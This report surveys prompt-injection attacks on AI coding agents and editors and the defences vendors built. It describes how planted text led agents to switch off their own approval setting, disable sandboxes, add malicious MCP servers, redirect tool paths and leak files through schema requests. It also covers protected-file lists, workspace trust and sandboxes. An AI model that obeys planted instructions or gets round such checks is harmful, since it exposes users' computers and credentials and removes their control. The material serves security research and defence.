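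This kind of isolation interferes less with a coding assistant's work, because a developer who previews a search box on their own site rarely needs the agent to be logged in to a bank. The files are harder to separate, because the preview has to load the project and the agent has to see the result.

A more flexible proposal extends the same-origin policy to the agent. The program keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent may contact none, because the program can't tell which of them influenced the model.

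This rule would prevent many leaks, but it would also block ordinary tasks. An agent that had read one airline's prices couldn't open a second airline's site to compare them. Web search would work only at the start of a conversation, since search results come from many sites. Trail of Bits also counts each file as a separate origin, so a coding assistant that strictly followed the rule couldn't look up any documentation online after reading two project files.

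Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* explains why the conflict is so hard to avoid. A browser agent's normal work includes reading one site and acting on another, so a rule against this would block the user's own tasks as well as attacks.

The extended policy also covers only web requests. It would not have stopped Cursor's agent from running a command, unless the developers treated commands as requests too. It also would not have stopped a local page in Codex from reading the disk, because the page's own script read it. The ordinary browser rule against reading other files is the right protection there. It would break some previews but would not make the agent less useful.

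Trail of Bits suggests two other measures that would be easier to add. Developers could replace general tools with narrow ones, such as one that works only with Gmail, but an agent might then need dozens of them and would struggle with any unfamiliar service. Developers could also show users the exact text that a page adds to the conversation. Trail of Bits expects people to approve long documents without reading them, so this would help mainly with short ones.

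It describes CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, as more promising. CaMeL uses two models. One plans the task from the user's request alone, while the other reads untrusted content but has no tools. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where the data came from and who may receive it. A planted instruction to email a private document would fail this check. The approach suits tasks that a model can plan in advance, but an agent testing a website often has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next.

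## File edits that the editor turns into running code

Editing files is most of a coding agent's job, and users would soon tire of approving every edit. In 2025, VS Code and Cursor both let the agent change files in the project folder without the user's approval, but normally required approval before it ran a terminal command. This rule makes sense for most files, because writing them is much safer than running a program, but not for the files an editor reads to find out which programs to start.

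### Files that an editor acts on

If an agent saves a note about parrots, nothing more happens, because no program acts on the note. A settings file is different. VS Code reloads its settings after each change, so a developer who picks a new font sees it at once. Most settings are as harmless as a font, but several kinds can lead to running code:

- Tool paths. An editor relies on outside programs, such as Git, which records the history of a project's code. A setting can hold the location of such a program. If an attacker changes the location, the editor starts the attacker's file the next time it needs the tool.
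- Tasks. These are saved commands for jobs such as building the project, and VS Code can run some of them automatically.
- MCP configuration. This file holds the command that starts each local MCP server.
- Hooks. These are commands that run at a fixed moment, for example when the agent finishes its turn.
- Permission settings. These determine which of the agent's actions need the user's approval.

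Many of these settings are stored in the project folder so that everyone on a team shares them, but that folder is also where the agent can write most freely.

In most of these attacks, the agent only edits a file. The editor then starts a program in response, as it would if the developer had made the edit. The user sees no request to run a terminal command because the agent never uses the terminal tool. The program may start immediately, at the end of the agent's turn, or when the user next opens the project.

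Criminals already plant such files. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm named Miasma, which spread in 2026 and used seven configuration files to start the same malicious program. The files were for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers (programs that install software libraries). A developer could trigger the worm by opening a folder or installing a project's libraries. Miasma's files arrived with the project, so the worm didn't need prompt injection. Prompt injection lets an attacker create the same files in a project that was clean when the developer opened it.

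### GitHub Copilot and its own permissions

In 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had earlier found the image leak in Copilot Chat, noticed that Copilot's agent in VS Code could create and change project files on disk without approval. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, he then looked for features controlled by settings in the project folder and found a setting that turned off every confirmation for the agent's tools. The setting was experimental but included in standard copies of VS Code.

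Rehberger demonstrated the attack by planting instructions in a source code file. When the developer asked Copilot about the file, the agent changed the setting, which took effect immediately. Without asking, the agent then ran a terminal command that opened the calculator. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. He also had the hijacked agent download malware that connected the computer to a remote control server.

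VS Code would normally have asked the user to approve the terminal command, but the agent could turn off this safeguard with a file edit that needed no approval. In Forever Security's test, Cursor's agent similarly turned off its own sandbox.

Rehberger also tried writing the instructions in invisible characters. This worked several times, but models often refused, and VS Code usually showed a warning about the characters. The attack also worked with a visible comment, which a developer could easily miss in a long file.

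Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem, and fixed it in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzouk seems to have found it independently. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists it as CVE-2025-53773, a command injection flaw with a CVSS score of 7.8. As of 13 August, CISA knew of no real attacks that exploited it.

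MITRE's record lists only one affected product, Visual Studio 2022, in versions 17.14.0 to 17.14.11. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different program, so VS Code users can't use the record to check whether their version is safe.

### The edit that came before the review

GitHub's review of VS Code, published in August 2025 and attributed by The Stack to Stepankin, found the same weakness through a different file. In one attack, which opened the calculator, the agent changed the command that starts GitHub's MCP server. VS Code always asked the user before calling a tool from such a server, but the attacker's command had already run when the server started.

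VS Code showed the user the edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but GitHub explains that the file had already changed on disk by then, so the "keep" button did nothing. The user could still undo the edit, but this did not reverse the effects of the program it had started.

VS Code's developers had a good reason to save edits early. An agent often changes several files in small steps and has to test them together, which it can't do if the edits are only in a review window. Stepankin notes that this attack is easier to notice than his two token leaks because the changed file appears on the screen. The user may still notice it too late to stop it.

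*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes the same problem in Cursor, which the security company Aim Labs found and named CurXecute. Cursor started any new server in its MCP configuration file without asking. It also saved the agent's suggested edits to that file before the user had accepted them, so the server's command ran even if the user then rejected the edit.

In Aim Labs' example, the user has connected Cursor to Slack, and an attacker posts a message in a public channel. Cursor fetches the message through the Slack MCP server. Instructions in the message lead the agent to "improve" the MCP configuration by adding an entry, and Cursor runs the command in that entry. Aim Labs used a harmless command that created an empty file. The attacker needs only permission to post where the agent will read, not access to the project or the computer.

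Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers added a fix to their code the next day. Abu says release 1.3 fixed it, but MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) lists all versions below 1.3.9 as affected, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum.

According to MITRE's record of the flaw, CVE-2025-54135, Cursor required approval to edit a dotfile (a file whose name starts with a dot and which usually holds settings) but not to create one. If a project had no MCP configuration file yet, the agent could therefore create one without approval.

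Intruder's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) lists severity scores of both 9.8 and 8.5 for this flaw, but the official record gives 8.6. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) describes the same gap in almost the same words, except that the agent creates an editor settings file instead of an MCP file. That second flaw scores 7.5, although an attacker can run code through either one. Cursor fixed both in version 1.3.9.

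### IDEsaster

The attacks on Copilot's permissions and Cursor's MCP file changed the agent's own settings. In December 2025, Marzouk published research on a broader problem, in which the agent attacks through ordinary features that the editors had offered for years. He named it IDEsaster, after the integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor with tools for building and testing programs.

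Over six months, Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which received CVE identifiers. They affected Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Cline and JetBrains' Junie, among others. He told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several of his attack chains worked on every AI editor he tested.

In each chain, planted text misleads the model, the agent makes a tool call that needs no approval, and a normal editor feature then causes the damage. The chains differ in which feature they use and what the attacker gains.

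| What the agent writes | What the editor does | What the attacker gains | Recorded flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project settings file | Starts a tool from a location the attacker chose | Code runs on the computer | CVE-2025-53773 (Copilot), CVE-2025-54130 (Cursor), CVE-2025-53536 (Roo Code), CVE-2025-55012 (Zed) |
| A workspace file, which covers several folders | Applies the settings in it | Code runs on the computer | CVE-2025-64660 (Copilot), CVE-2025-61590 (Cursor), CVE-2025-58372 (Roo Code) |
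| A data file that refers to an outside schema | Requests the schema from the attacker's server | Private data leaves the computer | CVE-2025-49150 (Cursor), CVE-2025-53097 (Roo Code), CVE-2025-58335 (Junie) |

An attacker can take control of the user's computer by getting the agent to edit the editor's settings file. In Marzouk's version, the edit changes the location of a tool that the editor runs anyway, such as Git or a checker for PHP code, so that the editor runs a file containing the attacker's code instead. This edit leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

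The schema route steals data without running the attacker's code on the computer, so a defence that watches only for new programs would miss it. Many settings and data files use the JSON format, and a JSON file can link to a schema, a separate document that lists which fields the file may contain. Editors fetch the schema to check the file for mistakes. In Marzouk's attack, the agent reads a private file and then writes a JSON file whose schema is on the attacker's server. The editor's request for the schema carries the private data. This is much like the leaks through remote images, except that the data leaves through the editor's file checker instead of the chat window.

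The two routes that run code work only if the agent can write files without approval. The Hacker News reports that this was the default for files inside the project folder, so the user didn't have to choose a risky setting or reopen the project.

Marzouk's explanation is that vendors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model". A threat model is a list of what attackers might do and which parts of a program they might use. He thinks vendors assumed the old features were safe because they had been there for years, and didn't consider what an agent could do with them.

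The evidence mostly supports him. Zed and Junie don't come from VS Code, so different teams left similar gaps when they added agents, without copying one company's mistake. But "ignore" is too strong for Cursor, which already asked before the agent edited an existing settings file. VS Code had also long treated project settings as dangerous, which is why it asks whether the user trusts a folder before it applies them fully. It asks when the user opens the folder, which made sense when a project's settings rarely changed afterwards without the developer's knowledge, but an agent can add a dangerous setting an hour after the user has answered.

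Many of the reported flaws are the same chain in different products, so the research is less varied than a count of the flaws would make it seem. The reported results also don't include how often a model followed the planted instructions. They are good evidence that the editors would act on a maliciously edited file, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker could get the model to write one.

### Why lists of protected files miss cases

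Developers usually fix this by listing sensitive files that the agent may not change without approval. This works only if they list every file that can start a program and the editor recognises each one however the agent refers to it, and Cursor's developers had trouble with both.

The fix for CVE-2025-54130 protected the editor's settings file but not workspace files, so Marzouk's workspace route still worked. VS Code, and therefore Cursor, lets a user open several folders at once and keeps their shared settings in a workspace file. The editor may create this file automatically, so the user may not know it exists. NVD's *CVE-2025-61590 Detail* explains that an agent could get around the earlier fix by writing to the workspace file. Cursor versions 1.6 and below were vulnerable, and version 1.7 fixed the flaw.

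CVE-2025-61593 affected a file that Cursor was already trying to protect. Windows and macOS normally ignore capitalisation in file names, but the protection in Cursor's command-line agent, a version of the assistant that runs in a terminal, did not. Planted text could therefore make the agent request the file with different capitalisation. This bypassed the protection but still opened the same file, which could lead to code running on the computer.

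The Cursor editor had the same mistake, listed as CVE-2025-59944. Lakera, a security company that employs one of the people who found the flaw, says the cause was a missing check on letter case and that version 1.7 of the editor fixed it. The records for both flaws appeared on 3 October 2025. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-61593 Detail* (2025), the developers had by then written a fix for the command-line agent but not released it, and the agent's own version 1.7 was still vulnerable.

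Links in the file system cause a similar problem, because a file that appears to be in the project can point to a location elsewhere on the disk. Cursor tried to find the file's real location before each write. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) reports that when this check failed, Cursor used the original path and wrote the file without asking. The flaw, which INCIBE rates as critical, affected versions before 3.0. Refusing to write whenever the check failed would have been safer, though it would occasionally have interrupted the user.

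VS Code's protection also had gaps. Version 1.104 began requiring the user's approval for edits to sensitive files, and version 1.105.0 fixed a bypass. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attacker who puts a malicious file in a project and waits for the user to have Copilot review it, and gives the vulnerability a severity score of only 5.0. Microsoft listed another bypass of the same protection, CVE-2025-62449, as path traversal, in which a program incorrectly determines which folder a file path leads to.

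Path traversal also caused CVE-2026-45482, which OSV's *CVE-2026-45482* (2026) describes as a way to bypass a security feature in Copilot and VS Code. Its severity score is 8.4. Microsoft fixed it in version 1.123.2 and knew of no attacks.

Lists can also miss files that belong to a different product. Rehberger warned in 2025 that developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent might rewrite another's configuration. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026) describes a related flaw from June 2026, in which Cursor read a settings file meant for Claude and ran the hooks in it without separate approval. An agent that created this file could make a command run outside its sandbox at the end of that turn and later ones. Once Cursor supported Claude's hooks, its protection needed to cover this file too. The flaw scores 8.5 under CVSS version 4, and Cursor 3.0.0 fixes it.

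Vendors add to these lists as they learn from such cases. According to *Permission modes*, documentation from the cloud data company Snowflake, the company's agent needs approval by default to edit VS Code's settings, anything in Git's own folder, workspace files, and many files that control how a project is built or which libraries it installs. Build files belong on the list because a build tool may run commands from them. But adding a library is a routine request, and the agent has to ask each time it changes the file that names the libraries. A more complete list therefore means more prompts, which users may stop reading.

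### What the vendors changed

VS Code's developers have fixed this in several ways. One fix limits edits outside the project folder. It would have stopped Stepankin's attack on the user's settings, but not Rehberger's, which changed a file inside the folder. Another fix requires confirmation for edits to sensitive files. GitHub (2025) announced it in September 2025, about a month after Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773. Developers who use VS Code can add their own patterns to the list of sensitive files.

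According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the editor asks for confirmation before it saves a sensitive edit, so it can't load the new settings until the user agrees. It saves ordinary edits to disk before the user reviews them. The user can then keep or undo them, but any program that reads the files in the meantime uses the changed version.

The confirmation covers supported editing tools, so an agent might change the same file with a terminal command instead. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that the editor has limited ability to detect file writes in terminal commands and that disguised commands can evade detection. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that the sandbox for terminal commands doesn't cover the built-in editing tools, which rely on the permission system. The settings-file attack therefore remains possible if a user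 turns on the sandbox but allows all edits.

In the same August 2025 review, GitHub listed a new dialog that asked users to trust an MCP server before it started. As of late 2026, VS Code trusts the servers configured in a project once the user has trusted the project, so they can start without this dialog. Servers from other sources may need their own approval, and VS Code can ask for approval again if their configuration changes. If an agent adds a server to a project that the user already trusts, the main protection is the confirmation before the edit.

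Cursor now also requires approval for changes to configuration files and for every MCP connection, according to Cursor's *Agent Security*. Another flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-54136, showed that an approval has to apply to the command and not just the server's name. According to SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*, an attacker who could change the project's files could replace the configuration of an MCP server that the user had already approved, and Cursor would run the new command without a warning. The attack resembles the "rug pull" used in tool poisoning.

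Not every vendor treated Marzouk's findings as flaws to repair. Anthropic addressed those in Claude Code with a security warning. A warning leaves the agent's abilities intact and may be enough for an expert who works only on their own projects, but it relies on the user to recognise a dangerous project or file.

Rehberger would prefer that agents change files only after a person has approved the change, and he notes that many other editors show the proposed change first. Requiring approval would stop most of these attacks before the file is changed. It would also prevent an agent from editing ten files and running the tests before it reports back, which is much of what people now use agents for. A narrower rule could keep the agent's permissions in a place it can't write to. That would have stopped the permission change in Copilot, but not the change to the location of Git.

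A list of protected files can't cover a project's ordinary source code, because the agent's job is to edit that code and the developer will eventually run it. An attacker could plant an instruction that makes the agent add a few malicious lines to an ordinary source file, which the editor would treat like any other. Some developers use auto-reload, which restarts their program whenever a file changes, and Cursor warns that the agent's changes might then run before anyone has reviewed them. Asking for confirmation before settings files change makes an attack harder to hide, but containing code that the developer runs on purpose requires limiting what the running program can access.

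### What remains in 2026

The flaws recorded in 2026 suggest that vendors have blocked many of the simplest ways for an agent's edit to run code. In several newer cases, the dangerous file is already in the project when the agent starts work, so the agent does not need to edit anything.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (July 2026) describes a flaw in Cursor for Windows that the security company Mindgard had reported, and gives it a severity score of 8.8. If a project contained a program with the same name as Git, Cursor ran that program when it opened the project and repeatedly afterwards, without any action by the model.

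In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor explained that it had considered the report out of scope for rewards because it regards the choice of projects as the customer's responsibility. It also pointed out that the attack worked only on Windows and only with a malicious file already in place. But developers often open strangers' projects, and few would expect this to start a program. Cursor also admitted that it had been slow to reply to the researcher. In August it changed the editor to find Git by itself and reject any copy inside the open folder, and it told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. This fix is stronger than adding another entry to a list because it limits which program Cursor will start, no matter who put the file there.

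Another Cursor flaw that month let a project run commands before the user decided whether to trust it. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Cursor fixed the flaw in three days and then closed the bug report as "informative", which usually means a company doesn't count the finding as a vulnerability. If vendors often fix such flaws without a public record, the CVE database will undercount them.

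Command-line coding agents have this problem too, not just graphical editors. In September 2026, the company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven of these agents, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). Git settings inside a project could make an agent run an attacker's command, in some cases before the user had answered whether to trust the folder. The command ran outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. Four of the flaws had no fix at the time, though the vendors may have fixed them since.

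Manifold wrote that the vulnerability "is not in the model, or in anything new" (quoted in Heaton, 2026, *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*). Git already offered the feature for legitimate reasons, and the agents used Git at startup to learn about the project. Heaton advises developers to stop using an agent just to find out what a project does if they received it as a zip file or shared folder.

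## Approval prompts, workspace trust and sandboxes

A coding agent has to run commands that nobody could list in advance, so vendors limit what the agent can do as well as training the model to refuse bad requests. They mostly use approval prompts, workspace trust and sandboxes. With an approval prompt, the user agrees to a single action, which works only if the user understands the action and is paying attention. With workspace trust, the user marks a whole project folder as trusted, and the editor then turns on features that can run code. This assumes that the user knows where the project came from. The operating system enforces a sandbox without relying on the user's judgment at the time, but the sandbox has to cover the right processes, and the agent must not be able to switch it off.

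### What an approval prompt can tell the user

Under VS Code's default permission level, "Manual permissions", common read-only commands still run without a prompt, as do commands that match a rule the user saved earlier. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so some shortcut of this kind is unavoidable. VS Code's documentation warns of approval fatigue, in which people who approve command after command pay less attention to each one.

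Saved approvals reduce the number of prompts, but each approval covers more. In VS Code, a user can approve all future commands that begin a certain way, such as with `npm run build`. That command runs whatever build steps the project's files define. If a misled agent changes those files, the approved command runs build steps the user has never seen.

Automatic rules have a similar weakness, because they check only a command's text before it runs. VS Code's documentation calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because the editor may fail to identify every part of a long command. Even a rule against a command only makes the editor ask the user first, rather than blocking the command.

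Some vendors now let a second model answer the prompts. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex users can send approval requests to a reviewer agent that checks for data theft, attempts to find passwords, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. It refuses anything it rates as a critical risk, and if the review breaks down, the action doesn't run. The reviewer doesn't get tired, but it is still a model, and an attacker may have influenced the request it is judging. Anthropic also offers a model that reviews actions in its coding agent, Claude Code. *Sandbox environments*, from Anthropic, describes this as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

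Users can also turn the prompts off. Version 1.110 of VS Code let them do this by typing a short command in the chat box, and GitHub suggested also using a sandbox when they do (GitHub, 2026).

An attentive user can still approve a malicious action. In Forever Security's attack on Cursor, the web page showed a setup button, so the agent's request to run a command could easily have looked like part of the setup. Approval prompts are most useful when the attacker's action doesn't fit the user's task, but an attacker who can guess the task can often choose an action that fits it.

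### What a user vouches for

Microsoft added workspace trust to VS Code in 2021. Users chose in a dialog whether to trust the people who wrote the files in a folder. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that VS Code can't determine whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the user usually knows whether it came from their company, a friend or a stranger.

If the user doesn't trust the folder, VS Code stays in Restricted Mode. The user can read and edit files, but the editor disables or limits the terminal, tasks, debugging, many extensions and the project settings that could start a program. It also disables AI agents completely. Microsoft's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, recommends Restricted Mode until the user has checked a project for malicious content, because an agent might read any file in the project, including one that contains a prompt injection.

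Trusting a folder turns all of this on at once, for that folder and every folder inside it. A developer who trusts the folder where they keep all their work won't get a warning about a stranger's project they save there later.

Asking users whether they trust a project's authors is better suited to stopping malicious code than prompt injection. A developer may have good reason to trust their own company's project, but a stranger can still file a bug report for it, and the agent may read a web page that nobody at the company has seen. Workspace trust doesn't cover text that arrives from elsewhere after the user has answered.

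The trust check also works only if the program makes it. The Eclipse Foundation's *Arbitrary Command Execution via Untrusted Workspace Task Definitions* describes a flaw in the open-source editor Theia that let versions before 1.69.0 run a project's tasks without requiring trust. If the project's settings also turned off confirmation for the agent's tools, sending any message in the AI chat could run the attacker's commands. According to SecurityBuzz's *New Vulnerability Exposes Developers to Silent Code Execution*, Cursor for a time came with workspace trust turned off, so a project could run a hidden task as soon as the user opened it, without the editor asking whether they trusted the folder.

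### Who is responsible after the user clicks "Trust"

On 20 January 2026, the security company Jamf described attackers who sent developers malicious projects, often as part of a fake job application. When the victim opened the project and agreed to trust it, VS Code processed the project's task file, which could run the attacker's commands. Jamf's report started a long argument on the forum Hacker News, where Daniel Imms of the VS Code team defended the editor.

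Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* presents the argument of Imms, a member of the VS Code team. He argues that VS Code has to run code from a project to offer features such as completion and testing, and that it first shows a large warning dialog where users can decline. He says turning off automatic tasks wouldn't make a trusted folder safe, because extensions and other features could still run its code. Imms wrote that "at a certain point, it's really on the user" not to say they trust things they don't. He keeps projects he knows in a trusted folder and unfamiliar ones in another.

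Critics replied that people dismiss such warnings without understanding them. One had used VS Code for years and still didn't know exactly what Restricted Mode was. Another thought the warning that the editor "may" run files sounded like boilerplate. Imms answered that "may" was accurate because extensions also depend on trust, so VS Code can't determine what trust will enable. The team had considered a more detailed dialog but decided it would be too much to read.

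His answer is honest, but it weakens his case, because VS Code doesn't determine whether the project is safe and the user doesn't know what will start if they agree. A user can reasonably say where a project came from but can't be expected to predict what a dozen extensions will do with it.

Anthropic and Microsoft relied on the same kind of trust when they declined Forever Security's reports about local pages that could read files across the disk. Gal Weizman of Forever told Zorz that an AI tool is unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

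Weizman's argument is stronger for agents than for ordinary editing. People can read a stranger's code in Restricted Mode, but VS Code disables the agent until they trust the folder. Anyone who wants an agent to explain the code has effectively decided to click "Trust" before seeing the prompt, so the click is weak evidence that the project is safe. The applicant in Jamf's example is in much the same position, since they probably can't finish the assignment without running it.

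The prompt protects anyone who declines, or who looks through the files first and notices something wrong, so Weizman goes too far in saying that it gives users no protection at all. He gives no figures for how many people always agree, and Imms gives none for how many decline.

VS Code and Claude Desktop were both supposed to confine a local page to its project folder, which would be pointless if trusting the folder gave the page access to the whole disk. This weakens what is probably the vendors' best argument for rejecting the reports, that a trusted project can already run programs, and a program running with the user's rights could read the disk anyway. A user who agrees to let a project's code run also hasn't necessarily agreed that opening a report will expose their passwords. Anthropic was also inconsistent, because it accepted a report of the problem that another company filed one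 day after Forever's.

### Safer defaults in VS Code

During the argument, Imms mentioned that the team planned to change how VS Code handled automatic tasks. The change arrived on 4 February 2026. VS Code no longer runs a project's tasks automatically unless the user has turned this on, according to Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026). This closes the route described in Jamf's report but, as Imms said, leaves others open.

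Imms had also said he highly doubted that VS Code would ever open everything in Restricted Mode, because it would confuse people. Since 24 June, however, new folders have opened in Restricted Mode, with a banner at the top instead of a dialog, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026). Microsoft also removed a button that trusted the whole parent folder, because it was easy to press by mistake. Zed made a similar change and now waits for permission before applying a new project's settings or starting its MCP servers.

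The new default is better for people who only want to look at a file. Under the old one, they had to answer a security question before seeing anything in the folder. The new default also keeps users protected if they ignore the banner, whereas users hurrying through the old dialog could easily click the wrong button.

Workspace trust does much less for someone who wants to use an agent, because they have to trust the folder before the agent will run. A read-only mode would give these users a middle option between trusting everything and having no agent. In this mode, the agent could read an untrusted project but couldn't use a terminal, edit files or contact other sites. It might still give a false summary, but it would have few ways to harm the computer.

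### What sandboxes restrict

When the user approves a command that builds the project, the command may start many other programs that the prompt doesn't show. A sandbox restricts those programs too. In Claude Code, the operating system runs each shell command inside the sandbox and enforces the same limits on every process the command starts. On macOS the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a feature of the operating system, and on Linux it uses a program called bubblewrap.

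The limits on files and on the network depend on each other. If a command can read private files and connect to any server, it can steal those files. If it has no network access but can change any file, it may be able to plant code that another program later runs with network access.

The table shows the defaults that vendors document. The details come from OpenAI's guide for Codex, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, Cursor's *Terminal* for Cursor, and Zed's and Kilo's own documentation. Kilo is a coding agent that runs as a VS Code extension. WSL2 is a Microsoft feature that runs Linux inside Windows.

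| Product | Sandbox on by default? | Where commands can write | Network access | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | Project and temporary folders | Off | Own Windows sandbox, or WSL2 |
| Claude Code | No | Project and temporary folders, and any the user adds | New domains need approval | WSL2 only |
| VS Code, Copilot sessions | User turns it on | Configured folders, which can include some outside the project | Open unless the user restricts it | Experimental |
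| Cursor | Yes | Project folder | Restricted | WSL2 only |
| Zed | Yes, since version 1.14 | Restricted | Restricted | Weaker under some conditions |
| Kilo | No | Allowed folders only | User can restrict it | None |

A sandbox that limits writing doesn't necessarily limit reading. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks access to them. Kilo doesn't restrict reading at all. Both therefore depend heavily on network limits to keep private data on the computer.

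VS Code's network default seems to have become looser. Its first experimental sandbox, in February 2026, blocked every domain. According to VS Code's current security guide, the sandbox for Copilot sessions allows outgoing connections by default. This probably breaks fewer builds, since many projects download libraries, but turning the sandbox on doesn't by itself stop data from leaking.

Claude Code sends a sandboxed command's traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested domain against a list. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted connections. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. The proxy relies on the domain name the command gives it, so code in the sandbox may be able to name an allowed site and reach a different one.

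Some sandboxes also protect files that could start programs later. Codex makes its own settings and Git's folder read-only, even inside the project. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, VS Code's project settings and the files that run when a terminal opens. The user can't exempt individual files from this block. These protections stop shell commands from changing some of the settings files an attacker could use, but an agent usually edits files with a separate tool.

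### What stays outside, and how agents get out

In Claude Code and VS Code, that separate tool runs outside the sandbox and relies on permission rules, as do Claude Code's web tools. Claude Code's local MCP servers and hooks run with the user's full access. VS Code's sandbox covers MCP servers and language servers (helper programs that check code) only if the user or an administrator configures it to. Zed's sandbox covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools but not extensions, project tasks or agents from other companies.

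In most of these products, the sandbox restricts only the commands that the agent runs in a terminal, though a user who turns it on could easily assume that it restricts the whole assistant.

Many agents can also ask to run commands outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the model can request this when a sandboxed command fails. Under the default settings the user gets a prompt, but the command runs without one if a saved rule allows it or the user has turned off all prompts. The sandbox is then no stronger than the approval system. In Forever Security's test, Cursor's agent left its sandbox. Claude Code has a strict mode that removes the option to rerun commands outside the sandbox, and Codex can run with its sandbox on and approval requests off, so the agent can't ask to leave the sandbox.

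Products also differ in what happens when the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. By default, Claude Code runs the command without the sandbox, but a setting makes it exit instead. Kilo refuses to run the tool and gives the reason. Kilo's choice is safer, because a user who has turned the sandbox on has probably stopped checking each command closely.

Vendors encourage users to replace approval prompts with sandboxes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents fewer interruptions as one of the main benefits, and Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking for approval. This works well if the sandbox has tight limits, but if commands can use the network freely and read the whole disk, the user has given up the prompt and gained little protection.

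### Isolating the whole agent

A developer can put the file tools, MCP servers and hooks behind the same boundary by running the entire agent in a container (an isolated environment on the same operating system) or a virtual machine (which has its own operating system). Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient for agents that work completely unattended, and tells users who skip permission prompts to isolate the whole process.

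A container or virtual machine protects only what the developer leaves out of it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including the user's Codex login. A developer who copies all their keys into the container has protected the laptop's other files, but not the accounts those keys open. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company requires the sandbox for its own staff's agents, lets them connect to expected sites, and requires approval before they contact an unfamiliar one.

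The results of an agent's work still have to leave the sandbox. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* that research that year found attackers could bypass sandbox protections where programs on the host trusted an agent's output. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises developers to review files changed in Docker's sandboxes before using them on their own computer, as they would review a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

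### If the model is fully misled

Suppose planted text has taken full control of the model, which now tries to send the user's SSH key to an attacker. Workspace trust does nothing here, because the user had to trust the folder before the agent could start. An approval prompt helps only if the attack triggers one and the user notices that something is wrong. The model can also describe the action in a reassuring way, so the user has to read the command itself, not the explanation.

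A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack, because the operating system enforces its limits "regardless of what the model chose to run", as Anthropic points out. With Claude Code's sandbox on, a shell command could read the key by default but couldn't connect to a new server without approval. The model might then try its built-in file and web tools, which are outside the sandbox, and the user would again be relying on permission rules.

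If the whole agent runs in a virtual machine that doesn't contain the key, none of the agent's tools can reach it unless the virtual machine has a flaw. Of these arrangements, only this one still protects the user's computer when the model is fully misled and the user approves everything. It works only if the agent can't change the virtual machine's limits and the virtual machine has no access to the user's other files or accounts. It can't protect the project, which the agent must be able to change and which the developer may later run on the real computer.

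## How much a model's own resistance protects the computer

Sandboxes and approval prompts matter most once planted text has misled the model. A model that ignored such text would stop many attacks earlier, and AI companies train their models to ignore it. Researchers test this resistance by planting many instructions and measuring the share that the model follows, called the attack success rate.

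### The same models in two editors

In 2025, Liu and colleagues measured how often Cursor and GitHub Copilot in VS Code followed malicious instructions planted in a project's rule file. They used 314 instructions, one per test, covering 70 known attack techniques, such as searching for passwords or creating a user account. In each test, a program opened the project, asked the agent to refactor it (improve the code's structure without changing what it does) and recorded the commands the agent ran. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the planted instruction.

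They tried the same two models in both editors on one project:

| Editor | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 69.1% | 76.8% |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | 52.2% | 41.1% |

Changing the editor affected the rate more than changing the model did. Claude's rate was 17 percentage points higher in Cursor than in Copilot, and Gemini's was 36 points higher. In the same editor, Gemini's rate was 8 points higher than Claude's in Cursor and 11 points lower in Copilot, so neither model was safer in both.

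Liu and colleagues had turned off approval prompts in both editors, so those prompts don't explain the gap. Each editor gives the model its own standing instructions and tools, and may present the rule file differently. The researchers couldn't see the agents' internal logs, so they couldn't tell which of these differences mattered. The editors may also have run the models with different settings. Each test ran only once and stopped after three minutes, so a slow agent could have looked like a resistant one.

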